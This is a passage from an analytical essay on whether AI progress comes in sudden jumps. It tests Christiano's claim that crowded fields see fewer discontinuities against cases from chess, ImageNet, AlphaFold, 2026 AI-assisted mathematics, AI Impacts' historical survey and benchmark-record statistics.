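A harder problem, which better figures for k and G wouldn't solve, is that effort increased at the same time as the methods improved. Erdil and colleagues warn that people invest more in fields that look promising, and DeepMind's project grew just as neural networks had begun to work well in Go. If the early results attracted the people, the gains that the formula attributes to the budget came partly from the method.

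### What a budget can't guarantee

The formula also assumes that a laboratory can turn money into useful work at a steady rate. Chan and colleagues list several reasons why it may not. Researchers duplicate one another's work, some valuable projects are hard to divide, and some steps take time. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more, and hiring more researchers doesn't make the run finish sooner. Effort squeezed into a few months should therefore achieve less than the same effort spread over several years.

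The standard equation also ignores differences in talent, because it adds researchers together as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. The same objection applies to counting heads in Go. DeepMind's twenty included Go specialists such as Silver and Huang, and twenty newcomers with the same computers might have produced something more like darkforest. A company can outbid others for such specialists only if they exist and are willing to join.

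New ideas can also arrive without a matching rise in spending. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to judge positions. The number of tests had been growing by an average of 23% a year, which would not have predicted a leap in that particular year. Erdil and colleagues included random jumps in their model, but its simulations rarely produced one that big.

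Computer chess provides an older example. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) cites a finding that a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, would have played at Garry Kasparov's level several years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did. Ordinary computers were already fast enough to beat Kasparov, but nobody yet knew how to write the better program, so IBM, which had far more money than any chess programmer, built a machine that searched 200 million positions a second.

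## What happened when large teams entered other fields?

IBM's work on chess is the closest precedent for DeepMind's work on Go. IBM was a rich company that hired specialists who had already built a strong chess program, paid for unusual hardware and beat the best human player. If a large laboratory's arrival usually causes a jump, chess should have had one in the 1990s. Image recognition, protein structure and, in 2026, mathematics are further tests. However, a small team made the leap in image recognition, and mathematics has no scale on which to measure a jump.

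### Chess

Before IBM entered the field, small teams built the strongest chess machines. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs built Belle, which reached master level in 1983. Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University followed with Deep Thought, which was rated around 2550 on the human scale in 1988. IBM hired members of that team a year later. The core group stayed small, and the added effort went mostly into chips designed for chess.

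This work produced Deep Blue, which first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the first game but lost the match 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). IBM then heavily upgraded the machine, and it won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

The two scores give a loose measure of IBM's progress. By the Elo formula, Deep Blue was about 120 points below Kasparov in 1996 and about 60 above him in 1997. Chess programs gained an average of 50 points a year, so a gain of 180 points is about three and a half years of progress. IBM made that gain in fifteen months, so the upgrade was a jump of a little over two years. The margin of error is wide because the estimate depends on only twelve games.

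Even this small jump disappears over a longer period. Kasparov was rated about 2800 in 1997, which puts Deep Blue at around 2850, or 300 points above Deep Thought. That is about 33 points a year over nine years, slower than the usual trend. Ordinary computers took up to nine years to catch up with Deep Blue. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

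AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in chess between 1984 and 2018, but its data left out IBM's Deep Blue, so the finding is not evidence about IBM. Its ratings data comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tests programs on standard hardware, and Deep Blue needed IBM's chips. The ratings mostly record competition between small commercial teams and, later, volunteers.

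The only irregularity on that list is a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. AI Impacts elsewhere dates what is probably the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years. The association moved some programs to much faster computers when a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. Grace could partly separate the two causes because other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a large jump for Rybka. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the time, which is roughly the gain the faster computers would produce.

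At 50 points a year, a four-year jump within one year is a gain of about 250 points. Without the 120 points from hardware, Rybka would have been less than two years ahead of the trend. Rybka was mainly the work of one programmer, Vasik Rajlich, so the largest jump in the chess ratings did not involve a large team.

DeepMind entered chess in 2017 with AlphaZero. According to DeepMind's paper from that year, AlphaZero trained for nine hours, with 5,000 TPUs generating the practice games, and then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. This score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or two years of progress, over a version of Stockfish that was already a year old. Critics objected that Stockfish had played without its opening book and with awkward time limits. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, which implies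 a lead of only about 50 points.

AlphaZero was therefore about a year ahead of the trend in chess, or perhaps not ahead at all. In Go, the same laboratory had used much the same method to get seven to twelve years ahead with the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and further ahead with AlphaGo Zero. This comparison is the best evidence in any of these fields for Christiano's premise about crowded fields, because only the game differs. Programmers had been improving chess programs in small steps for decades, and Stockfish's developers were testing changes every day.

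But the games differ in other ways too. Strong chess programs draw most of their games, which shrinks their rating differences. Handwritten rules also judge chess positions fairly well, so a neural network had less to add in chess than in Go, where nobody had managed to write good rules. Some of the contrast would probably have remained even if the two fields had been equally crowded.

Stockfish's jump in 2020 shows that a busy field can still overlook a useful idea. Yu Nasu, a programmer of shogi (Japanese chess), had designed a small neural network that ran fast on ordinary processors. The idea came from shogi hobbyists and had been public for two years when Stockfish's developers adopted it. The program gained around 100 rating points at once, about as much as AlphaZero's lead in its first match.

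### Image recognition

The best-known leap in modern AI before AlphaGo came from three people at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. In 2012 they entered AlexNet, a deep neural network, in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. A program may suggest five labels for each photograph and is marked wrong if none is right. AlexNet got 16.4% of the photographs wrong, whereas every team in the contest's first two years had got at least 25% wrong.

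Company laboratories led the ImageNet image-recognition contest before AlexNet. A team from the electronics firm NEC and its university partners won in 2010, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011. With AlexNet, the record passed from large organisations to a small academic group, the reverse of what happened in Go. AlexNet trained on two gaming GPUs for five or six days, or about 12 GPU-days, compared with about 1,450 for AlphaGo's networks.

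AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three, four or six years, depending on the scale. The difference is easy to reproduce from the winning error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011:

| Scale | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | AlexNet's gain | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 |
| Number of times the error rate halved | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 |
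| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 |

AI Impacts prefers the second and third scales, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. A second version of AlexNet, trained on extra images, reached an error rate of 15.3%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives this figure. With this version, the jump on the third scale is seven years. None of these numbers is very reliable, because the trend is based on a single year's improvement.

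Extra effort by the winners does not explain this jump. Every team had the same training images, and any of them could have afforded two gaming GPUs. Networks of the same general type were already reading handwritten digits in the 1990s. The Toronto group made them much bigger, found better ways to train them, and believed they would work when most of the field did not. Yudkowsky's remark that AlphaGo contained little new technology and still broke the trend would fit AlexNet even better.

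ImageNet still gives Christiano's account some support. It was a big investment, with over a million labelled training pictures, and big networks had little to learn from before it existed. Effort had therefore risen, but it had gone into data that was open to everyone. This can explain why image recognition was ready to improve quickly, but not why one team was so far ahead of the others in 2012.

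The lead lasted about a year. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* notes that only one or two entries in 2012 used deep learning, and almost all did the following year. Google bought the Toronto group's start-up in 2013, and large companies then spent heavily on image recognition. In this field the leap attracted the money, so the fact that the two came close together in Go does not show that the money caused the leap.

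### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and biologists have tried for decades to compute the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 they have compared their methods in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers choose proteins whose structures are not yet public, so entrants can't look up the answers.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100, and a random guess gets 20 to 30. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) write in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that a prediction scoring above about 50 usually has the right overall shape, and one above 75 has many of the fine details right. If a prediction scores above 90, the organisers consider the chain's backbone about as accurate as an experimental measurement.

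Unlike computer Go, protein structure prediction already had many researchers. In 2018, 98 research groups from 21 countries entered CASP. The groups of David Baker and Yang Zhang, both at American universities, usually finished close together at the top. DeepMind entered for the first time that year and won with its program AlphaFold.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist whose own program was also in the contest, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that DeepMind's win had advanced the record by about 1.8 times the normal amount between contests. Since contests are two years apart, this put the record about 1.6 years ahead of the usual pace. Zhang's group, in second place, had improved by almost exactly the normal amount.

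AlQuraishi based "normal" progress on the contests from 2012 to 2016, which followed about ten years of almost no progress. Including those years would make the jump much larger. But the field was speeding up before DeepMind arrived. Many methods first predict which amino acids in the chain end up close together, and for years only about 20% of the best group's most confident predictions were correct. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that this rose to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, when several groups did about equally well by using deep neural networks.

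The second leap came in 2020 and was far bigger. AlphaFold 2, an entirely new design, had a median score of 92.4. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, compared the results with what he had expected after the previous contest:

| Milestone | When AlQuraishi had expected it | What DeepMind achieved in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score between 70 and 90 | 2022 | 92.4 |
| Scores above 90 for most proteins | Late 2020s | About two-thirds of targets |
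| Typical error of 4 ångströms in the position of the chain | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms |

An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre. DeepMind reached the second milestone seven to nine years earlier than AlQuraishi had forecast. But he had not written that forecast down in 2018 and recalled it only after seeing the result, so it is weaker evidence than a trend.

The jump looks smaller for the hardest proteins, those with no known relatives to copy from. In 2018 AlQuraishi calculated that average scores on these would reach about 85 in 2022 if the trend, including AlphaFold's first result, continued. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) reported that the best predictions for the hardest targets scored about 85 in the 2020 contest, in their overview *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. By this comparison, which mixes slightly different averages,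 AlphaFold 2 was only two years early. Most of the surprise was in the fine details of the structures, which AlQuraishi had thought might need detailed physics simulations.

DeepMind was clearly ahead in 2020. Other groups beat it on only four of the 96 targets. On a different measure, scored from 0 to 1, *Protein Structure Prediction* reports an average of 0.91 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.74 for Baker's group, the next best.

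### Did DeepMind outspend the biologists?

DeepMind added few people to the field. AlQuraishi estimated that its 2018 team had about ten people and that the academics working on the problem numbered in the low hundreds, so DeepMind added a tenth at most. If a field's accumulated effort grows by 10% a year, the logarithmic formula implies that a lasting 10% increase in effort eventually adds one year of progress. That could nearly explain the first AlphaFold but not the second, even if the team had doubled by then.

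Computing power is better evidence for the role of effort, though not overwhelming evidence. AlphaFold 2 trained on about 128 TPUs for several weeks, a lot for a university but far fewer than the 5,000 that generated AlphaZero's games. AlQuraishi was more surprised that DeepMind used 5 to 40 GPUs for hours or days to make one prediction. His own group had spent two years on a similar method of adjusting atoms directly in three dimensions, and the computing it needed had slowed them.

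AlQuraishi credited half of the 2018 gain to ideas and half to engineering. The main idea was simple. Most programs predicted only whether two amino acids were close together, but DeepMind's predicted how likely each possible distance between them was. It then converted these probabilities into a score for the whole protein and adjusted the chain until the score stopped improving. Jinbo Xu, an academic, had also begun to predict distances, but his program kept only the most likely one for each pair. Zhang had a more sophisticated way of folding the chain.

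According to AlQuraishi, Xu's and Zhang's methods together might have rivalled AlphaFold. Nobody combined them, because academic groups kept their methods secret until each contest was over. DeepMind's researchers shared results with one another constantly and had professional software engineers, whom university laboratories almost entirely lacked. In 2020 AlQuraishi gave most of the credit to the particular people on the team and said that a different group within DeepMind would probably have had a different result. He ranked the way DeepMind organised its work next, ahead of its resources.

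This suggests a change to Christiano's explanation. A hundred small teams that hide their work from one another may leave easy gains for a single team of twenty, so a field's total effort can be large while its biggest coordinated effort is small. Protein structure also had less money than its many competing groups imply, so it is doubtful that the field was crowded when measured by funding. AlQuraishi complained that drug companies, which had the most to gain, had spent practically nothing on the problem.

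The order of DeepMind's two leaps is harder to fit into Christiano's account. If a large laboratory makes the easy gains when it arrives, its first result should be the surprising one. AlQuraishi reasoned this way in 2018, warning that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and that its engineering might not bring the same benefit again. Two years later, DeepMind made a much bigger leap with a new design, even though its competitors had studied its methods.

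Other groups caught up with the first AlphaFold in less than two years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that by 2020 they had passed its 2018 level, some of them with automatic programs that anyone could use. DeepMind at first gave only a vague outline of AlphaFold 2's method, which AlQuraishi criticised sharply. But by July 2021, about eight months after the contest, Baker's group had come close to its accuracy with a program called RoseTTAFold. The group apparently needed to know only that the problem could be solved and roughly how.

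### Mathematics in 2026

Until recently, mathematicians worked alone or in small groups, as computer Go programmers had. Then AI laboratories entered the field with enormous computing power. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

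Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis and his later work with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows by hand so that the total broke down, while most specialists were using computer simulations to look for flows that break down. By 2023 they had done this for fluids without friction, but the prize problem requires a smooth outside force, and the force in their solution was not smooth.

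OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what the company added:

1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents used a new internal model that had been in training since 28 August.
2. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
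3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without friction or an outside force, in around 50 hours. OpenAI gave their solution to the other agents and moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes.
4. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model when one became available.
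5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. Another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used about 180 times as many agent-hours as the group that solved the easier problem.

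It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because the model, the number of agents and the hint from the easier problem all changed within a few days. OpenAI has not published a test with fewer agents or an older model, comparable to DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo with parts removed. Meanwhile, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used several companies' models to solve a related problem about fluids without friction, and had a computer-checked proof by 22 August, without 10,000 agents. This suggests that Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba's strategy, together with models as good as those available that summer, was enough to get close. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI benefited from his and Alpöge's use of its products. OpenAI denies having seen their work, though it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use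 had helped to improve its models.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about very differently. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeros of a certain function, which determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Konstantin Kakaes, writing in Quanta Magazine, contrasted the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

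The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and depend only on Lean's standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors. It is hard to say whether to count this as the work of an individual or a laboratory. One mathematician guided it, but he worked for Anthropic, which built Claude and spent far more on it than any mathematics department could afford.

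### Can anyone turn a proof into years?

There is no agreed way to measure how many years ahead of the trend these results were. A conjecture is either proved or not, so there are no earlier records to fit a trend to. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but that does not show how far ahead of the trend the proof came, because nobody had a trend that predicted a date for it.

A few results do come with numbers, and they show how little the usual formula helps. Before the full proof, an internal version of Claude had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that it raised a lower bound concerning the function's zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. The old figure matches the share of zeros that mathematicians had proved to lie where Riemann predicted. That share was one third in 1974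 and reached 41.6% in 2020, a rise of about 0.18 percentage points a year:

25.6 / 0.18 − 6 ≈ 136 years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts would class this as a large jump. But the earlier gains came mostly from refining one method, and nobody expected that method to keep improving at the same rate until it reached 100%. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis either.

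In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude agents to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The agents finished in eleven days, and the only human contribution to the mathematics was the one-line statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a human project with a similar aim since 2024, with funding for five years. Claude finished about three years before that funding was due to end, though the length of a grant is an even weaker guide than a forecast to when people would have finished.

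Computer science has a more natural measure, which is how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Any algorithm that finds one has to look at every possible link, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. An algorithm that makes random choices achieved this minimum growth rate in the 1990s. Bernard Chazelle's *A minimum spanning tree algorithm with inverse-Ackermann type complexity* (2000), one of the earlier results listed in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), came extremely close without random choices. Its running time had one extra factor, which grows so slowly that it stays below about five for any network a computer could store.

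On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor. The improvement is tiny in practice, but it settles a theoretical question that had been open for decades. No later algorithm can beat its rate of growth, so a count of years would mean little here.

The three had no laboratory backing them. Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to check, simplify and explain the work. The model is available to the public, so any other specialist could have asked it the same question. The budget of algorithm research doesn't include the computing that made the difference. Go had benefited from outside spending in the same way when DeepMind borrowed residual networks from image recognition.

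Gains also spread quickly when the model is on sale to the public. By the end of November, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) had cited the spanning tree algorithm in work on another classic problem, finding the shortest routes through a network. Its acknowledgements credit the same model and an earlier version with help on some of the proofs.

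## Are jumps rarer where more effort is spent?

The contrast between DeepMind's results in Go and chess fits Christiano's premise about crowded fields, but two games are too few to establish a general rule about technology.

### Why easy gains should run out

People who compete to improve something usually try the easy and promising ideas first. If hundreds of them have worked on it for years, somebody has probably already tried any idea that would bring a large gain for little work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* compares researchers to foragers who strip the ground around a new camp and then have to walk further every day. But the first seven-foot-tall forager can still find fruit near the camp that nobody else could reach. A laboratory with much more computing power than its rivals might be in the same position.

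Random draws give a simple mathematical version of the argument. Suppose every attempt at a record is a draw from the same distribution, and the record is the best result so far. After N attempts, the chance that the next one beats them all is

1 / (N + 1)

The chance that the next attempt sets a record is 10% after nine attempts and 0.1% after 999, so a newcomer to a crowded field will rarely set one. But if results follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are vastly better than the rest, a new record typically beats the old one by the same factor after 999 attempts as after nine. Crowding would then make big steps rarer per attempt, but not smaller.

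Real records don't follow this model closely. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, point out that if people make attempts at a constant rate, the wait for each new record should be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. In the data they studied, the waits stayed constant or grew slowly. The model can fit this pattern if we assume that the number of attempts grows exponentially, but with enough freedom to choose the growth rate and the distribution, we could make it fit almost any history.

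*Science is mining not foraging*, a reply to the foraging argument, suggests that research is more like digging tunnels that later researchers can use to get further. On this view, the best returns come from questions that have only just become possible to work on, and progress is slow on old questions that everybody cares about. A new tool could therefore bring easy gains back to a crowded field, as small neural networks did for Stockfish in 2020.

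### What did AI Impacts find?

The broadest evidence on how often jumps happen comes from AI Impacts, which studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the 38 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, partly from suggestions by outsiders, so they describe the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

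Many of these jumps came from trends so noisy or short that a surprising record meant little. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts only ten events that were clearly more than a century ahead of the trend:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
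| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
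| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large clear jump in any year. These jumps made up 1.4% of new records but 14% of all progress. Grace concluded that they were more common than expected, though still not very common.

The type of measure mattered a lot. AI Impacts distinguished measures of overall performance from features, which are desirable but not a product's main purpose. The size of a ship is a feature, while the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day with a gin is close to the machine's whole purpose.

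| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more per trend | Trends with a jump of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Overall performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | None |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

This is roughly what the argument from easy gains predicts. Shipowners mostly want profitable ships, so nobody had a strong reason to build the biggest one possible until Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It was inaccurate and fired small shells. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

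However, the difference between the categories is less certain than the table suggests. Four overlapping trends in the height of structures had five to eight jumps each, and two trends in the size of Royal Navy ships had 17 between them. These six trends account for at least half of the 73 jumps in product features, and some buildings count several times. The naval jumps also depend on the choice of curve. Grace notes that warships grew along something close to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. Against that curve, all 17 jumps disappear and the *Great Eastern* is only 11 or 13 years early.

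Seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900, including those of less than a century of progress, happened by 1960. Research spending has grown enormously since then, so greater effort may have smoothed progress. But this evidence is weak, because there are only nine jumps and several come from records for crossing the Atlantic, where faster vehicles did not count until they had enough range.

Grace says the survey leaves open the question of how effort affects jumps. Answering it would require estimating how many people were trying to improve each measure before it jumped. The survey's categories are only a rough substitute for that estimate, because a feature can attract a lot of money and an overall measure can be neglected.

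### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump on the list that clearly mattered to the world. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosion, though its evidence was weak.

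Money was part of the cause of the jump to nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and Grace presumes that this was a sharp rise over earlier spending on explosives research. Scientists had also only recently discovered fission, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. Nuclear weapons also have a threshold, because a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

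The logarithmic formula for effort gives some idea of how much the money could explain. If effort had been growing by 1% a year, a lasting thousandfold rise would eventually be worth

ln 1000 / ln 1.01 ≈ 690 years of progress

Effort would need to have grown by only 0.1% a year beforehand to reach 7,000 years. Such slow growth is hard to believe for explosives research in the century of Alfred Nobel and the First World War. Chemists with the same budget could not have produced anything comparable, because chemical reactions release far less energy than fission. Spending was necessary to build the bomb in wartime, but it doesn't explain most of the jump.

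Christiano accepts nuclear weapons as an exception and thinks people could have made excellent arguments in advance that they would be different. He asks for a comparable argument about AI. The example still shows that heavy competition over an old technology does little to prevent a sudden jump from a new one based on different physics.

### Large improvements in machine-learning records

A more systematic test would include ordinary records as well as famous ones. Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 improvements up to November 2021 on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. To compare gains across benchmarks, they converted each error rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, cutting the error rate from 50% to 27% is about as large a gain as cutting it from 5% to 1.9%.

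They fitted a curve in which improvements shrink as records accumulate:

typical size of the nth improvement = C × n^(−0.57)

C differs from one benchmark to another. The tenth improvement is typically about 27% as large as the first. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the curve to 254 benchmarks, leaving out the latest record of each, and used it to predict those records. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement.

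Individual records varied widely around the curve. The top of the range that contains 95% of them is about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that an improvement ten times the recent size should happen about once in 50 records, but their worked example gives that frequency for an improvement a little over seven times the typical size. With the scatter they report, an improvement ten times the typical size would happen about once in 60 to 90 records.

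The size of a jump can be converted into years by assuming a pace of progress. On a benchmark with two equal improvements a year, an improvement ten times the usual size is worth five years of progress. It arrives half a year after the last record, so it is 4.5 years ahead of the trend. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui gained about 1,200 Elo points over Crazy Stone. If a typical Go record had come once a year and gained 200 points, AlphaGo's improvement would be six times the usual size, which should happen about once in 25 records. Go was not in the data, so this is only an illustration, but by this estimate a jump of that size looks unusual rather than extraordinary.

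The results only partly support the argument from easy gains. Improvements get smaller on benchmarks where people have already set many records, but the scatter around the curve stays the same relative to the typical improvement. The size of a jump in years depends on that ratio, so a late record on such a benchmark could be as far ahead of its trend as an early one, even though the gain is smaller.

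The machine learning histories are too short to test that conclusion. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, too few to tell whether the scatter narrows later. Erdil and Sevilla had better data from speedrunning, in which people try to finish a computer game as fast as possible. Across 1,731 records in 25 categories, the scatter stayed roughly constant as records accumulated. Some of those histories contained abrupt changes of slope, which the model does not account for. For machine learning, they could not establish whether improvements shrink as a power of n or exponentially.

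The study also included no figures for effort. The number of past records is a poor substitute, since one rich laboratory might set three records while a hundred small teams fail to set any.

### Where does a field end?

Even with better data, the answer would depend on what counts as a field. Explosives were a crowded field in 1940, because armies and chemical companies had worked on them for generations, but nuclear explosives were new. Go programmers had competed for decades, but only two teams had trained deep networks on Go by the end of 2014. The Wright brothers had few rivals in powered aeroplanes, but many more if balloons and airships count.

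This is a serious problem for Christiano's premise, because a premise that can be reconciled with any outcome can't be used to predict one. After any surprise, a defender can say that the winning method was an uncrowded field of its own. If a small group built powerful AI next year with an unfamiliar technique, a defender could say that many people had worked on AI but few had worked on that technique.

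Christiano answers by grouping technologies according to the task they perform. He would be surprised if a technology few people worked on rapidly beat the record at a task many people care about, even one as broad as making money. He accepts that this happens occasionally but thinks it accounts for a small share of progress. He argues that a new approach to a valuable task usually starts out worse than the old one and attracts investment well before it takes the lead, so observers can watch two fairly smooth curves converge. He gives solar power and digital computers as examples.

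He also expects the largest project that can appear without warning to become smaller relative to the field. A private team might put 20 person-years into a project before announcing it, so the result looks sudden to outsiders. That was a large share of all the work on computer Go, but it is a tiny share of the work on AI today.

Counting only the effort spent on a specific task makes it much easier to test whether jumps are rarer where more effort is spent, but AlphaFold 2 is then a difficult case. Many research groups were already competing to predict protein structures when it came out well ahead of expectations. Those groups' small budgets and secrecy may explain the jump, but citing them adds conditions to the definition of "crowded" after the result is known.

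Whether a jump appears can also depend on the task being measured. AI Impacts measured a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of a short transatlantic message when the first telegraph cable opened. That cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. On a broader measure, which multiplies the capacity of a communication link by its length, AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015.

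Even if progress is smoother in fields where more effort is spent, the smooth progress may be what attracts the effort. A field with many small, profitable improvements gives many people something useful to do, while one that depends on a few difficult ideas attracts fewer people. If that is why so many people work on AI, their number is good evidence that small improvements are available now, but weaker evidence that no large jump is coming.

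### A test with the boundary fixed in advance

A fair test would have to settle the disputed choices before anyone knew the results:

1. Choose a large number of tasks by a fixed rule, for example every public benchmark with at least five past records. Do not select those that look likely to jump.
2. For each task, estimate the money, people and computing power devoted to it over the previous three years, by any method. Divide the tasks into a high-effort half and a low-effort half.
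3. Fix the scale, the curve for the old trend, and the size of improvement that will count as a jump.
4. Record every improvement for several years and compare the share of jumps in the two halves.

If Christiano's premise is right, the share of cases with jumps should be clearly lower in the high-effort half. Similar shares in both halves would be evidence against it, and nobody could then explain away a surprising jump by reclassifying its field as one that had received little effort. Historians could run the same test on old records, as long as the people estimating effort did not know where the jumps were.

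The test would need a lot of data. If tenfold improvements made up 2% of records in neglected tasks and 1% in crowded ones, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2,300 records in each half. The total is roughly three times what Erdil and Sevilla had. Jumps of a century are far too rare to use in such a test.

### Does a jump in one game matter for AI in general?

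Even a firm result about separate tasks would not settle what to expect of AI that can do almost everything. Yudkowsky drew a broad lesson from Go in MIRI's October 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. "Foom" refers to his older debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge about each subject and on components from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger with a simpler design, and one laboratory pulled far ahead. Programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that he too would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

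Hanson had already responded to the earlier AlphaGo in *How Different AGI Software*. He agreed that a small, secretive team can sometimes greatly improve a single product, but he argued that most value comes from many small improvements. A nation's economy grows more steadily than any one firm because it combines thousands of firms. An AI with human-level ability at nearly all economically important work would cover a range of tasks closer to a nation's than to a product's. A Go program has a narrow range, so Hanson did not consider its jump an obvious outlier. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2016), he added that the human brain seems to have many modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less an improvement to one helps the whole.

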